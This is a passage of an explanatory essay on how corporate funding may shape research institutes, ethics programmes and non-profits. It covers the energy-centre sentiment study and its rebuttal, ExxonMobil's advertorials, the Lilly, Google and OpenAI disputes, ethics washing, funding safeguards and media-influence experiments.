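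## Text analyses of company-funded institutes and corporate essays

Researchers can compare what dozens of institutes with different funders have written, although they can't compare Harvard's programme with the one that might have existed without IBM. There are usually too many reports to read closely, so researchers often use software that counts words, scores tone or groups passages by theme. The results are useful only if the software measures what the researchers think it measures, and scholars have argued at length about whether it does in the case of university energy centres.

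### Natural gas at university energy centres

Natural gas burns more cleanly than coal or oil, and its supporters have presented it as a fuel for the transition to renewable energy. But it is mostly methane, which warms the climate at least 28 times as much as carbon dioxide when it leaks. An energy centre's view of gas therefore matters to the companies that sell it and to climate policy.

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) analysed reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They looked up each centre's main donors on its website and in its reports, and sorted the centres by how much they depended on fossil fuel companies. The centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received particularly large donations. The researchers then used VADER, a program that rates the tone of a text from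 −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources.

Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel money wrote more positively about natural gas than other centres did, and as positively as the American Gas Association, which promotes gas. They also wrote more positively about gas than about renewables, while the less dependent centres favoured solar and hydroelectric power over gas. In reports and tweets, the heavily funded centres were more positive when they mentioned companies that funded them.

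### The dispute over the scores

Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal, both professors at Columbia, wrote the main rebuttal. Bordoff has an obvious interest in the outcome because he is the founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres in the study. But other researchers can check most of the objections against the data.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, first object that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. They tested it on "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", which scored 0.735. VADER adds up scores for the individual words on its list and converts the total, s, to s/√(s² + 15). Here only "happy" (2.7) and "natural" (1.5) count, so s is 4.2 and the result is 0.735. Unless researchers correct for this, the words "natural gas" will raise a sentence's score.

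A word-counting tool can also misclassify neutral sentences about a risk. "The inspector measured the risk of a fatal explosion at the gas plant" and "The inspector measured the safety of the gas plant" could describe the same visit, and neither expresses an opinion. The tool would rate the first as negative, because of words like "risk" and "fatal", and the second as positive, because of "safety". It could therefore rate an institute that describes dangers plainly as more hostile to a technology than one that prefers to write about safety.

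Bordoff and Heal judged that about a third of the study's 1,556 "sentences" mentioning natural gas in Columbia's reports were tables, page headers, references or jumbled columns. VADER rated almost 80% of these non-sentences as positive. A page header containing only a web address, a report title, a date, page numbers and the centre's name scored 0.56.

Bordoff and Heal then asked ChatGPT to rate the attitude to natural gas in each of the 1,556 passages. It rated 24% as positive, 65% as neutral and 11% as negative, whereas VADER had rated 68% as positive and split the rest evenly between neutral and negative. ChatGPT can be asked about gas specifically, but having people score a sample would have been a better check on both tools. The bigger limitation is that this comparison covered only Columbia. If VADER overrates gas by the same amount at every centre, the difference between centres remains.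 VADER's errors could create that difference only if they were larger at the heavily funded centres, for instance because their reports contained more tables and headers about gas.

The second objection is that the study compares centres that work on different topics. Columbia's centre studies geopolitics, markets and economic development as well as climate change, while many of the less dependent centres concentrate on sustainability. A report on a gas pipeline between Russia and China will discuss gas differently from one on methane emissions. Bordoff and Heal also mention Columbia's work on Russia cutting gas exports to Europe after invading Ukraine, but that is a poor example because the Columbia reports in the study end in 2020, before the cuts. Their general point is still sound, but the choice of topic may itself depend on funding. If oil companies prefer to support centres that study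 energy security, comparing only centres with the same topics would hide part of the effect of funding.

Bordoff and Heal's third objection is that the study emphasised results that fitted its argument. The less dependent centres scored gas above wind power, so their preference for renewables applied only to solar and hydroelectric power. Yet Gizmodo quotes Papp, who co-wrote the study, as saying that these centres "show a pro-renewable energy preference". Bordoff and Heal add, in *Comments on Almond et al*, that the less dependent centres were more favourable to oil than the heavily funded ones, even though most of the donor companies earn far more from oil than from gas. One could reply that companies had more to gain from favourable research on gas because gas, unlike oil, had a plausible claim to help the climate. But this explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted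 the oil result in advance.

In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) list the comment they submitted to the journal and a longer paper they had posted on SSRN, a site for research papers, by September 2025. The journal does not appear to have corrected or retracted the original article.

### What remains of the energy study

The study is reasonable evidence that heavily funded centres used more positive words in passages that mentioned gas, but weak evidence that they viewed gas more favourably. Bordoff and Heal point out that Almond and colleagues acknowledge the study provides no causal evidence about funding. Rescoring the passages from all 26 centres with a tool that measures attitudes to gas would show whether those attitudes really differed.

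The finding about the names of donor companies does not depend on attitudes to gas, but it may simply reflect centres thanking their donors and announcing joint events, which VADER would rate as positive. One passage from a Columbia report, mainly a title page and acknowledgements, scored 0.89.

Almond and colleagues also found that only 23% of reports from the Columbia, MIT and Stanford centres between 2009 and 2020 explicitly acknowledged their funding. This count doesn't depend on VADER. Many centres outside these three published nothing about their funders.

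*Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies* describes the safeguards at Bordoff's centre. Oil and gas producers were expected to provide about 15% of the centre's revenue that year, mostly as general gifts with no research promised in return. Several companies give similar amounts, so none is indispensable, and outside experts review the centre's reports without knowing who wrote them. These safeguards make it harder for a donor to dictate a conclusion, but they do not prevent industrial selection. Bordoff accepts that even unrestricted gifts can involve implicit promises.

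People still cite the study, partly because there is so little other research on the subject. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia* reports that researchers went through about 14,000 academic articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding in all industries and found only seven that discussed fossil fuels.

### ExxonMobil's paid essays

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, avoided two of the energy study's problems. They read the documents instead of scoring them by computer, and they compared what one company told different audiences, so they did not need a matching group of other organisations. Their 187 documents included 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion essays that ran on the opinion pages of *The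 New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

The researchers recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. One researcher classified every document, and both independently classified a random sample of 36 to check that they agreed. They gave the same code to 93% of the passages on this question. They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, when the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion.

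Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. The internal documents were mostly older than the advertorials, but the pattern was similar when Supran and Oreskes compared only overlapping years. None of the advertorials mentioned the risk that oil and gas reserves would become worthless if governments restricted fossil fuels, which 24 of the other documents discussed.

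ExxonMobil's vice president Vijay Swarup objected that the study covered less than 3% of the company's advertorials in the newspaper and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged. The distinction matters because if Exxon had known about climate change while Mobil published the doubts, neither company would have contradicted itself. Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University.

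In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on human-caused climate change, so most of the rest were irrelevant. They had since examined 1,448 advertisements, including those Swarup had pointed to, and said the results strengthened their conclusion. They also cited a 1983 report in which Mobil described scientists' concern that burning fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature and flood coastal cities. Mobil noted considerable uncertainty about how severe the effects would be, but the report shows that the company knew about the danger years before its advertorials questioned it.

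Supran and Oreskes also revealed that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the review, which Swarup had not disclosed. This is a good reason to read the review carefully, but it does not show that the review's criticisms were wrong. Supran and Oreskes's answers on the sample and the merger are more persuasive because they rest on documents that others can read.

ExxonMobil openly published the advertorials as its own, so they cannot show whether its money changes what independent writers say. They do show that a company can support sound research, as ExxonMobil did with its scientists' papers, and still mislead the public about the same subject.

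### Themes in climate-sceptical writing

Companies can also support organisations that make such arguments in their own names. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2016) examined organisations that opposed the scientific consensus. It covered texts published between 1993 and 2013, including press releases, policy statements, blog posts and conference transcripts. Common Dreams (2015) reports that the study analysed more than 39 million words from 164 organisations and identified ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations as especially influential funders.

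Farrell used software to identify themes in the texts instead of scoring their tone, which avoids having to decide whether a sentence is positive. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), two themes became more prominent among organisations with corporate funding: that the climate changes in natural cycles, and that carbon dioxide has benefits. Writers who use the first theme deny that humans are responsible, while those who use the second can accept that people are adding carbon dioxide to the air but present it as good news.

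All the organisations in the study were already sceptical, so it does not simply contrast funded sceptics with unfunded scientists. But companies may have chosen to fund organisations that were already making the arguments the companies preferred. Later researchers tried to link funding to more specific claims. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* combined a collection of sceptical texts with funding records, but gaps in the records left only 14 observations, far too few to separate the effect of funding from other differences between organisations.

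Software for recognising arguments has improved since then. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find contrarian arguments in speeches to the US Congress. Better classification would help establish which arguments the energy centres made, but it can't show whether they would have made them without the funding.

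### Gifts to charities and comments on regulations

Researchers can get closer to an answer if they know when the money arrived. American federal agencies must publish most new rules in draft, then invite and consider public comments. Companies and non-profits, such as charities, research groups and campaigns, both comment, but officials may trust the non-profits more because they seem to have no commercial interest. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations.

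Non-profits comment on the same rules as the companies that fund them, but this may only reflect shared interests, as when a drug company supports a health charity and both comment on health rules. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared the comments of each company and non-profit pair in years with a recent gift and years without one. A lasting shared interest cannot explain a difference between those years, because it is present in all of them.

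On average, a given company and non-profit commented on the same rule in 0.175% of years. The table shows how much higher this figure was when the company had given the non-profit money that year or the year before.

| What the comparison takes into account | Increase, in percentage points | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, the company and the non-profit | 0.727 | 415% |
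| The year and the particular pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The particular pair, and how active each side was that year | 0.080 | 46% |

Comparing each pair with itself removed almost nine-tenths of the raw difference, which suggests that most of it came from companies supporting non-profits with similar interests. The increase that remained was still large in relative terms, at 76%. In the strictest comparison, joint comments became more common after a gift, but gifts did not become more common in the year after joint comments. If the two sides had simply grown closer over several years, gifts should also have become more common after joint comments.

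The timing could also have another explanation. A company might give money to a non-profit when a new rule happens to put them on the same side, so that the non-profit can afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation". In "comments for sale", by contrast, the non-profit changes its position to get the money. Facilitation works much like industrial selection, and officials who do not know about the gift will overestimate how much independent support the company has.

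The comments also became more alike in wording. For example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for poor families and minorities. The following year, the bank and the institute both objected that a proposed mortgage rule would keep people from buying homes. The institute had its own good reasons to worry about this, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse it of deception. Across all pairs, a recent gift was associated with an increase in similarity of about 6% of a standard deviation, which is small and only marginally significant.

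Similar words can also express opposite opinions, so the researchers compared the tone of the comments. They used a word list designed for business because a standard list counted words such as "foreign" as negative. Gifts had no clear relationship with how closely the two sides agreed in tone. Recipients were therefore unlikely to be borrowing their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, but there was also no sign that they had moved closer to their donors' opinions.

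In some individual cases, a non-profit seems to have adopted a donor's position in exchange for money. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it submitted comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The state commission later cited these comments when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90%. After a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation, an association of children's dentists stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and described the evidence as "unclear". Journalists and campaigners uncovered many of these cases because they looked suspicious, so the cases do not show how often non-profits change their positions for money.

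Regulators seem to have taken these comments into account. When a recent recipient of a company's gifts had commented on the same rule, the agency's published explanation of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment, by about 16% of a standard deviation. Accounting for the company's lobbying spending did not change this result. The influence may depend on officials not knowing about the gift. In a 2010 email about outside support for Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, a company executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

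Research institutes may be harder to influence than other non-profits. Research groups and policy organisations commented on rules more often than average, but gifts seemed to affect their commenting less. The statistical evidence for this smaller effect is weak.

Bertrand and colleagues could use this method because American foundations must report every grant above $5,000, and agencies keep dated copies of the comments they receive. They could not trace gifts that companies made directly. Almond and colleagues found few records of the size or timing of donations to energy centres, so researchers could not easily check whether a centre's reports on gas changed after a gift. Universities could make that comparison possible by publishing the dates and amounts.

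## What happened when sponsored ethics programmes criticised their sponsors

Letters, emails and conflicting accounts have become public from a few disputes in which a company disliked something published by a programme it paid for. The records that Bertrand and colleagues used can't show what companies do in such cases.

### Eli Lilly and the Hastings Center

The Hastings Center is an American bioethics institute, which studies moral questions in medicine. Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, gave it $25,000 a year. *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) describes this as the center's largest annual corporate donation. Carl Elliott, a philosopher, had helped put together the journal issue that caused the trouble, so he was not a neutral observer.

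That spring 2000 issue of the *Hastings Center Report* contained five articles on Prozac, the most critical by the psychiatrist David Healy. Healy's *Academic Stalking and Brand Fascism* (2008) summarises his argument that Prozac was not particularly effective, and that it seemed effective largely because negative trials went unreported and companies concealed data on its hazards. Lilly stopped its gift, citing the issue, and called the information in the articles "biased and scientifically unfounded". This is the clearest of the cases because nobody disputes that the center lost Lilly's money over the criticism.

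The psychologist James Coyne thought the journal had misled its readers too. In *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005), he points out that the article did not disclose Healy's work as an expert witness in lawsuits against Lilly. The editor told Coyne that the journal would probably have added a note if it had had a disclosure policy at the time, and that the episode had prompted it to adopt one. Healy replies that Coyne had consulted for drug companies, including Lilly. Both complaints are reasonable, since readers needed to know who was paying the author as well as who was paying the center.

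An editor who sees a donor leave after a critical article learns that criticising a sponsor can lose its funding, whether or not the article was right. This is so even though a company is entitled to stop supporting a journal it considers inaccurate. Elliott reports that some bioethicists were encouraged that the editors had published regardless of Lilly's reaction, while others thought that editors who faced this choice often enough would eventually give in to their funders.

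What happened to Healy next is much harder to interpret. In late 2000, Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health withdrew a job offer to him after he gave a lecture there that touched on Prozac and suicide. Lilly had contributed more than $1.5 million to the centre's fundraising drive. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that the centre's chief executive denied any connection and blamed Healy's "extreme views". Healy later accepted a legal settlement and announced that drug companies had played no part in the decision.

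### Google and New America

By 2017, the Washington think tank New America had received $21 million from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company. The think tank's Open Markets programme, led by Barry Lynn, criticised the growing power of large companies, including technology companies.

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn's team published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. *The New York Times* reported that Schmidt complained to Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive. *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, the Benton Institute's extract from that report, describes how the statement disappeared from the think tank's website and returned a few hours later. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that his group would have to leave.

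Slaughter wrote to Lynn that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of his work, but also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". Publicly, New America (2017) attributed the break to Lynn's "repeated refusal" to meet its standards of openness and collegiality. Slaughter later said she had wanted to warn Schmidt before the statement appeared. In The Register's *A furious think-tank boss, Google, and an academic 'fired'* (2017), she calls such a warning "a defensible minimum courtesy" to a funder. Lynn maintained that Google's reaction was the real reason for the break.

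Emails obtained by The Intercept (2017) show that Slaughter and Lynn had argued about Google's money a year earlier. Open Markets had organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked monopolies. Slaughter complained that Google had received no warning, said she was trying to expand New America's relationship with the company, and told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". Worry about funding therefore probably affected her view of Lynn, even if Schmidt never made a threat. It is unclear from the emails whether she would have kept Lynn if he had been easier to work with.

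New America dismissed Lynn on 30 August, the day the newspaper published its story, and his team left to form an independent organisation. A Google spokesperson said the company respected the "independence, personnel decisions, and policy perspectives" of the groups it supported and would continue to fund New America (Hackett, 2017, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*).

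### Google's ethics council and its ethics researchers

Google's external ethics council did not last long enough to criticise the company, though it is often listed among these clashes. Walker announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They were to serve for the rest of the year and meet four times, advising Google on questions such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

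Thousands of Google employees then signed a letter against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it "can't function as we wanted". The case shows that a company can close an ethics council before its members' announced term ends. It isn't evidence that Google punishes criticism, because the pressure came from its own staff.

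Timnit Gebru left Google the following year after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which were important to the company's business. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team as employees, which gave them less protection than an outside institute would have had. Google had often promoted Gebru's work to show its commitment to AI ethics, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). The paper, which Gebru co-wrote in 2020, discussed the models' environmental costs and biases, among other things. Google told her to retract it or remove Google employees' names from it.

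Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* publishes Gebru's email to colleagues and the reply from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had heard nothing from them for two months except requests for updates. She then received an order to retract it within about a week, and her manager would only read her the objections from a confidential document. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks. He said it overlooked research on making models more efficient and less biased.

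The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gebru could have kept one department informed for months and still been late for the formal review. But missing references are a normal reason to revise a paper, and Dean's objections do not explain why Google wanted this one withdrawn instead. Dean later conceded, in a statement carried by NDTV, that the paper made valid points, but said its gaps "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it".

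Gebru and Google were in conflict over more than the paper. In her email, Gebru also accused Google of mistreating Black employees and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, the documents made no difference. She set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted about the paper. Google treated this as a resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her.

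More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken security rules (Fortune, 2021). A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Dean apologised for how Google had handled Gebru's exit and promised a clearer process for approving papers. The disputed paper appeared at a computing conference that year with Gebru's name on it. Emily Bender, a co-author, was a professor at the University of Washington, so Google could keep its name off the paper but had little power to stop publication.

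### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's economic research group began inside a team that studied how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded this team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The economists moved to another part of the company.

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the group was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems. Outsiders can't see the unpublished findings, so they can't tell whether managers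 were suppressing bad news or rejecting weak work.

OpenAI has since published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which introduces a study of 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. Morningstar presented the main result, that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, as a reply to gloomier forecasts. If that share applies to all 148 million, it comes to nearly 27 million jobs. OpenAI therefore published a figure that its critics could use, though it encouraged a calm interpretation.

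Another OpenAI researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned in February 2026 with an essay in *The New York Times* about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI says it will label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig doubts these promises will last. She published the essay as she left, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have tolerated it from a current employee.

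### Critics who kept their funding

Open Markets was also tolerated for most of its life. New America pointed out that after more than ten years, the programme's position was "not news to Google". The think tank kept receiving money after the Warren conference, and the programme survived for another year. But Lynn's emails show that he had set some limits himself. He discouraged Warren from giving her speech at New America's annual conference, as she had originally planned, because it might make senior people uncomfortable.

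Lilly had tolerated Healy too. He had been writing about antidepressants and suicide since 1991, including in books for general readers. He says Lilly responded by asking him to consult for the company and inviting him to meetings. He thinks the 2000 article was received differently because it both warned of suicide and attacked how companies marketed the drugs. By then he was also a witness in lawsuits, so his articles could have hurt Lilly in court as well as embarrassing it.

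A clearer counter-example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts and suspend accounts. In May 2021 the board ruled that Facebook had imposed a "vague, standardless penalty" on Donald Trump and was trying to avoid its responsibilities. The following year, Meta added $150 million to the trust that pays for the board. The company may have found a critical board useful, since one that always agreed with it would have had no credibility. Meta limits the kinds of case the board can decide and can reject its broader recommendations.

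IBM also continued its funding at Harvard after Anthony Oettinger attacked educational technology. His criticism, like the Oversight Board's rulings, did not challenge the sponsor's main business. Lynn, however, wanted governments to act against Google's market power, and in her paper, Gebru questioned a technology that the company would soon depend on heavily. These cases suggest that sponsors tolerate criticism more easily when it does not threaten their main source of income, but there are too few to establish a pattern.

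### Why the known cases give no rate

Journalists report dismissals, but they rarely report that a company read a critical paper and renewed the grant. Suppose 200 sponsored programmes have criticisms of their sponsors, and half keep quiet. Of the 100 that speak up, ten lose their funding. If the press covers eight of those ten and two of the ninety that keep their funding, sponsors will seem to punish 80% of their critics when the true figure is 10%.

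The record in this example also omits the 100 programmes that kept quiet, where sponsors had the most influence. A low rate of punishment is therefore weak evidence that sponsors are tolerant, because programmes may have learned what not to publish.

Self-censorship occasionally leaves evidence. Healy obtained Lilly's internal notes on his activities. One praised a well-attended talk and added, "Lesson no sponsor if Healy present in future". If a conference organiser had heard about this and invited someone else, there would have been no public row. Elliott argues that medical centres depend so heavily on corporate money that companies don't need to make threats. After leaving New America, Lynn's team told The Intercept that such pressure was common among Washington think tanks and that "the only unusual aspect" was that Google had been caught. Insiders may well know of other cases, but nobody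 has counted them.

Dean defended Google by writing that it had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues. To judge from this how tolerant Google was of criticism, we would need to know how many of those papers criticised its own products, and how many others their authors had softened before submitting them.

### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is the charge that a company uses ethical talk or programmes to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Critics made similar accusations in medicine before AI companies had ethics teams. Rampton quotes Elliott on a $1.8 million task force that Lilly funded to study the ethics of rationing certain drugs and services. At the time, people promoting one of Lilly's drugs were arguing it was "unethical not to use the drug". Elliott called the task force a brilliant strategy because it convinced bioethicists that they were working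 for social justice. The members could have been sincere, which would have made them more useful to Lilly.

Defenders reply that people inside a company can change its products before anyone is harmed. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and looked for ways to make its development methods less harmful to disadvantaged groups. She found strong support among her colleagues. She, Gebru and others later proposed "model cards", short documents that explain what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Google and many other developers now publish them. An outside critic could have suggested model cards, but would have found it harder to get engineers to adopt them. But model cards cost a company fairly little, so they don't show that insiders can stop a profitable product.

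Some defenders reject the demand for independence. Evan DeRenzo, a bioethicist who charged a drug company by the hour, told Elliott that "objectivity is a myth", since everyone cares how their work turns out. Thomas Donaldson, who directed an ethics programme at the Wharton School, compared ethics consultants to auditors, saying that companies pay auditors too, and that auditors stay honest because they need a good reputation. Elliott's answer to Donaldson is convincing. Someone else can check a company's accounts and discover that the auditor ignored a fraud, but ethicists disagree so widely that an outsider can't tell whether one changed her mind for good reasons or for money.

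Elliott also argues that it doesn't matter whether the money has any influence. A policeman who takes money to overlook a speeding driver and then writes the ticket anyway has still taken a bribe. This argument applies best to people who present themselves as impartial judges of a company, and less well to someone like Mitchell, whose employer was obvious to everyone.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti criticises companies for reducing ethics to a tool for avoiding regulation. She also criticises opponents who dismiss ethics as nothing more than that tool, which she calls "ethics bashing". Bietti defends moral philosophy as a way to work out what people ought to do, including whether a company should regulate itself. On this view, a corporate sponsor doesn't make an argument worthless, but ethics loses much of its value in a programme that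 may consider only how to build a product well, not whether to build it. Outsiders can therefore look at whether a programme has ever recommended against something profitable, and whether the company listened.

### What different safeguards protect

Programmes can protect themselves against some kinds of pressure, but each safeguard leaves the sponsor other ways to influence them.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What the sponsor can still do |
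|---|---|---|
| Endowment or irrevocable trust | Income after a dispute | Choose the first staff, or decline to add money later |
| Fixed terms | Members' posts | Abolish the whole body, or not reappoint critics |
| Several funders | Survival if one funder leaves | Combine with others that have the same interests |
| Publication rights | Release of unwelcome findings | Choose the researchers, limit the data, or end the next project |

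An endowment is the strongest protection for an existing programme because the sponsor can't take the money back, which is also why few companies are likely to offer one. A trust that needs topping up, like the Oversight Board's, protects a programme only until the money runs low.

Fixed terms matter most for people whose job may require them to reject a project. Elliott describes commercial review boards, which companies pay to judge whether medical experiments are ethical. The lawyer Trudo Lemmens pointed out to him that members usually have no guaranteed term, so a board can dismiss anyone who objects to a client's study. Google's council shows that a fixed term must also be backed by a contract or an independent body.

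Having several funders helps only if the programme can afford to lose the largest. The Hastings Center could manage without Lilly's $25,000 a year, while New America had received $21 million from Google and Schmidt and hoped for more. Bordoff's energy centre takes money from several oil and gas companies so that it can afford to lose any one of them, but those companies would probably dislike the same findings.

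Publication rights would have addressed the disputes at Google and OpenAI most directly. The Hastings Center's 2022 *Policy on Acceptance of Gifts and Grants from Corporations and Corporate Foundations* gives the center "exclusive and autonomous control" over its research and publications. The center also refuses anonymous corporate gifts, and it may require money from several sources or ask a company to leave the room while its experts deliberate. The policy also relaxed an older rule that the center could take only gifts unconnected to a particular project. The center reasoned that bioethicists can study some industry practices only in partnership with industry.

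OpenAI (2026) offers outside economists a similar partnership through its Economic Research Exchange, which is meant to produce "credible, independent evidence" about AI's effects on work. The announcement mentions "review processes" but not who decides whether a finding can be published, though the contracts may settle this. If they give OpenAI a veto, outside economists could be in the position Cunningham described. Even if the economists had a full right to publish, OpenAI would still control which projects it accepts, much as Meta controls the questions in its research collaborations.

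Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it protects readers more than it protects programmes. BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?* reports Elliott's view that disclosure is not enough, because doctors who accept gifts remain more likely to prescribe the giver's drugs even when they believe they are unaffected. Coyne found a different weakness in one of Healy's later disclosures, which listed about twenty companies without amounts or dates. A reader might conclude that so many ties cancelled one another out, and could not tell which one mattered.

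Most of these protections depend on an agreement that the sponsor can't change alone. OpenAI has assured its talk show, TBPN, of its independence, and describes a section of its blog as a home for "independent voices". Both statements would be worth much more if someone outside the company could enforce them.

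## Experiments and surveys on whether sponsored ideas reach the public

Researchers can control who sees an article, or when it appears, and then measure what people do. This lets them test a venue's influence on its audience more directly than most other steps between a company's payment and public concern. The closest evidence comes from studies of small independent outlets, paid content on a news site, and a course for judges partly funded by corporations.

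### Small outlets and national discussion

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each run, the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate or food. Two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each planned an article about it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and chose one at random for publication. They used the other week to estimate how much people would have discussed the policy area without the articles. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

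About three extra articles led to roughly 13,000 extra Twitter posts on the articles' policy area over the following week. That was 62.7% of the posts on an ordinary day, or about 10% of the week's total. The effect was largest on the first day and was gone by the sixth. It was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and in every region. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side the articles favoured, though some people may have spoken up without changing their minds.

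This is good evidence that a few small outlets can get many more people talking about a subject by covering it at the same time. A company could try this with its own magazine, talk show and institute. But the outlets in the experiment were independent, so their readers had no sponsor to be suspicious of. King and colleagues also chose quiet weeks where they could, and they measured posts on one website, not how seriously people took a problem. A new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much discussion.

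### Paid content and unfamiliar outlets

King later worked on a study that did include paid content. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues worked with Focus Online, a large German news site that sells space for "sponsored content" over which its editors have little control. They ran four experiments, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, with about 15,000 participants in total. They randomly assigned each participant to a true or a false story, presented either as news or as sponsored content. They measured the effect of each kind of content by comparing the answers of people who had read the true story with those of people who had read the false one. After the crime stories, for example, they could ask whether crime in Germany was falling, which it was at the time.

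News stories strongly affected participants' factual beliefs, and sponsored content had only a modestly smaller effect. The sponsorship label therefore gave readers little protection against false claims. But neither had a detectable short-term effect on political attitudes or policy preferences. If company magazines work the same way, they could teach readers facts about a risk without changing what readers think governments should do about it. However, readers usually don't know the sponsors of such content, and they might be more careful if they saw a famous AI company's name.

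Obscurity seems to hinder a new outlet more than distrust does. In *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, Peterson and Allamong (2022) ran two survey experiments with about 11,000 Americans. They first asked people which outlets they would choose to read, then randomly assigned them to see an article from a familiar outlet, the same article under an unfamiliar outlet's name, or no article. People were far less willing to choose the unfamiliar outlets, but on average those outlets moved opinion about as much as the familiar ones did, even among people who would have preferred to avoid them. Peterson and Allamong attribute this to people judging unknown outlets neutrally and not trusting the well-known ones much either.

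These participants shifted their opinions, while the German ones did not. The experiments differed in country, subject and method, so it is hard to say why. *When Do Sources Persuade?* doesn't resolve the question of trust either. Researchers invented a news outlet and made some participants trust it more, for up to ten days. The extra trust made its opinion pieces somewhat more persuasive on partisan topics, but not on a less political one.

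A company that starts a magazine could therefore influence the readers it finds, but may struggle to find them. It could avoid that difficulty by buying an outlet that already has an audience.

### Economics courses for judges

A venue can be influential with a small audience if that audience makes important decisions. In 1976 Henry Manne, an American legal scholar, founded the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which gave judges an intensive course in economics. The course promoted "law and economics", the practice of evaluating laws by their costs, benefits and incentives. According to Tech Deeps' *Manne seminars* (2019), its backers included corporations and conservative funders such as the Olin Foundation. By 1999 almost half of all federal judges had attended.

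Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course affected the judges' work by comparing each judge's decisions before and after attending. Simply comparing judges who attended with those who did not would be misleading if conservative judges were keener to go. Suppose a judge ruled against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 46% afterwards, while colleagues on the same court who did not attend went from 40% to 42%. The course would then account for four of the six percentage points, and changes affecting the whole court would account for the other two.

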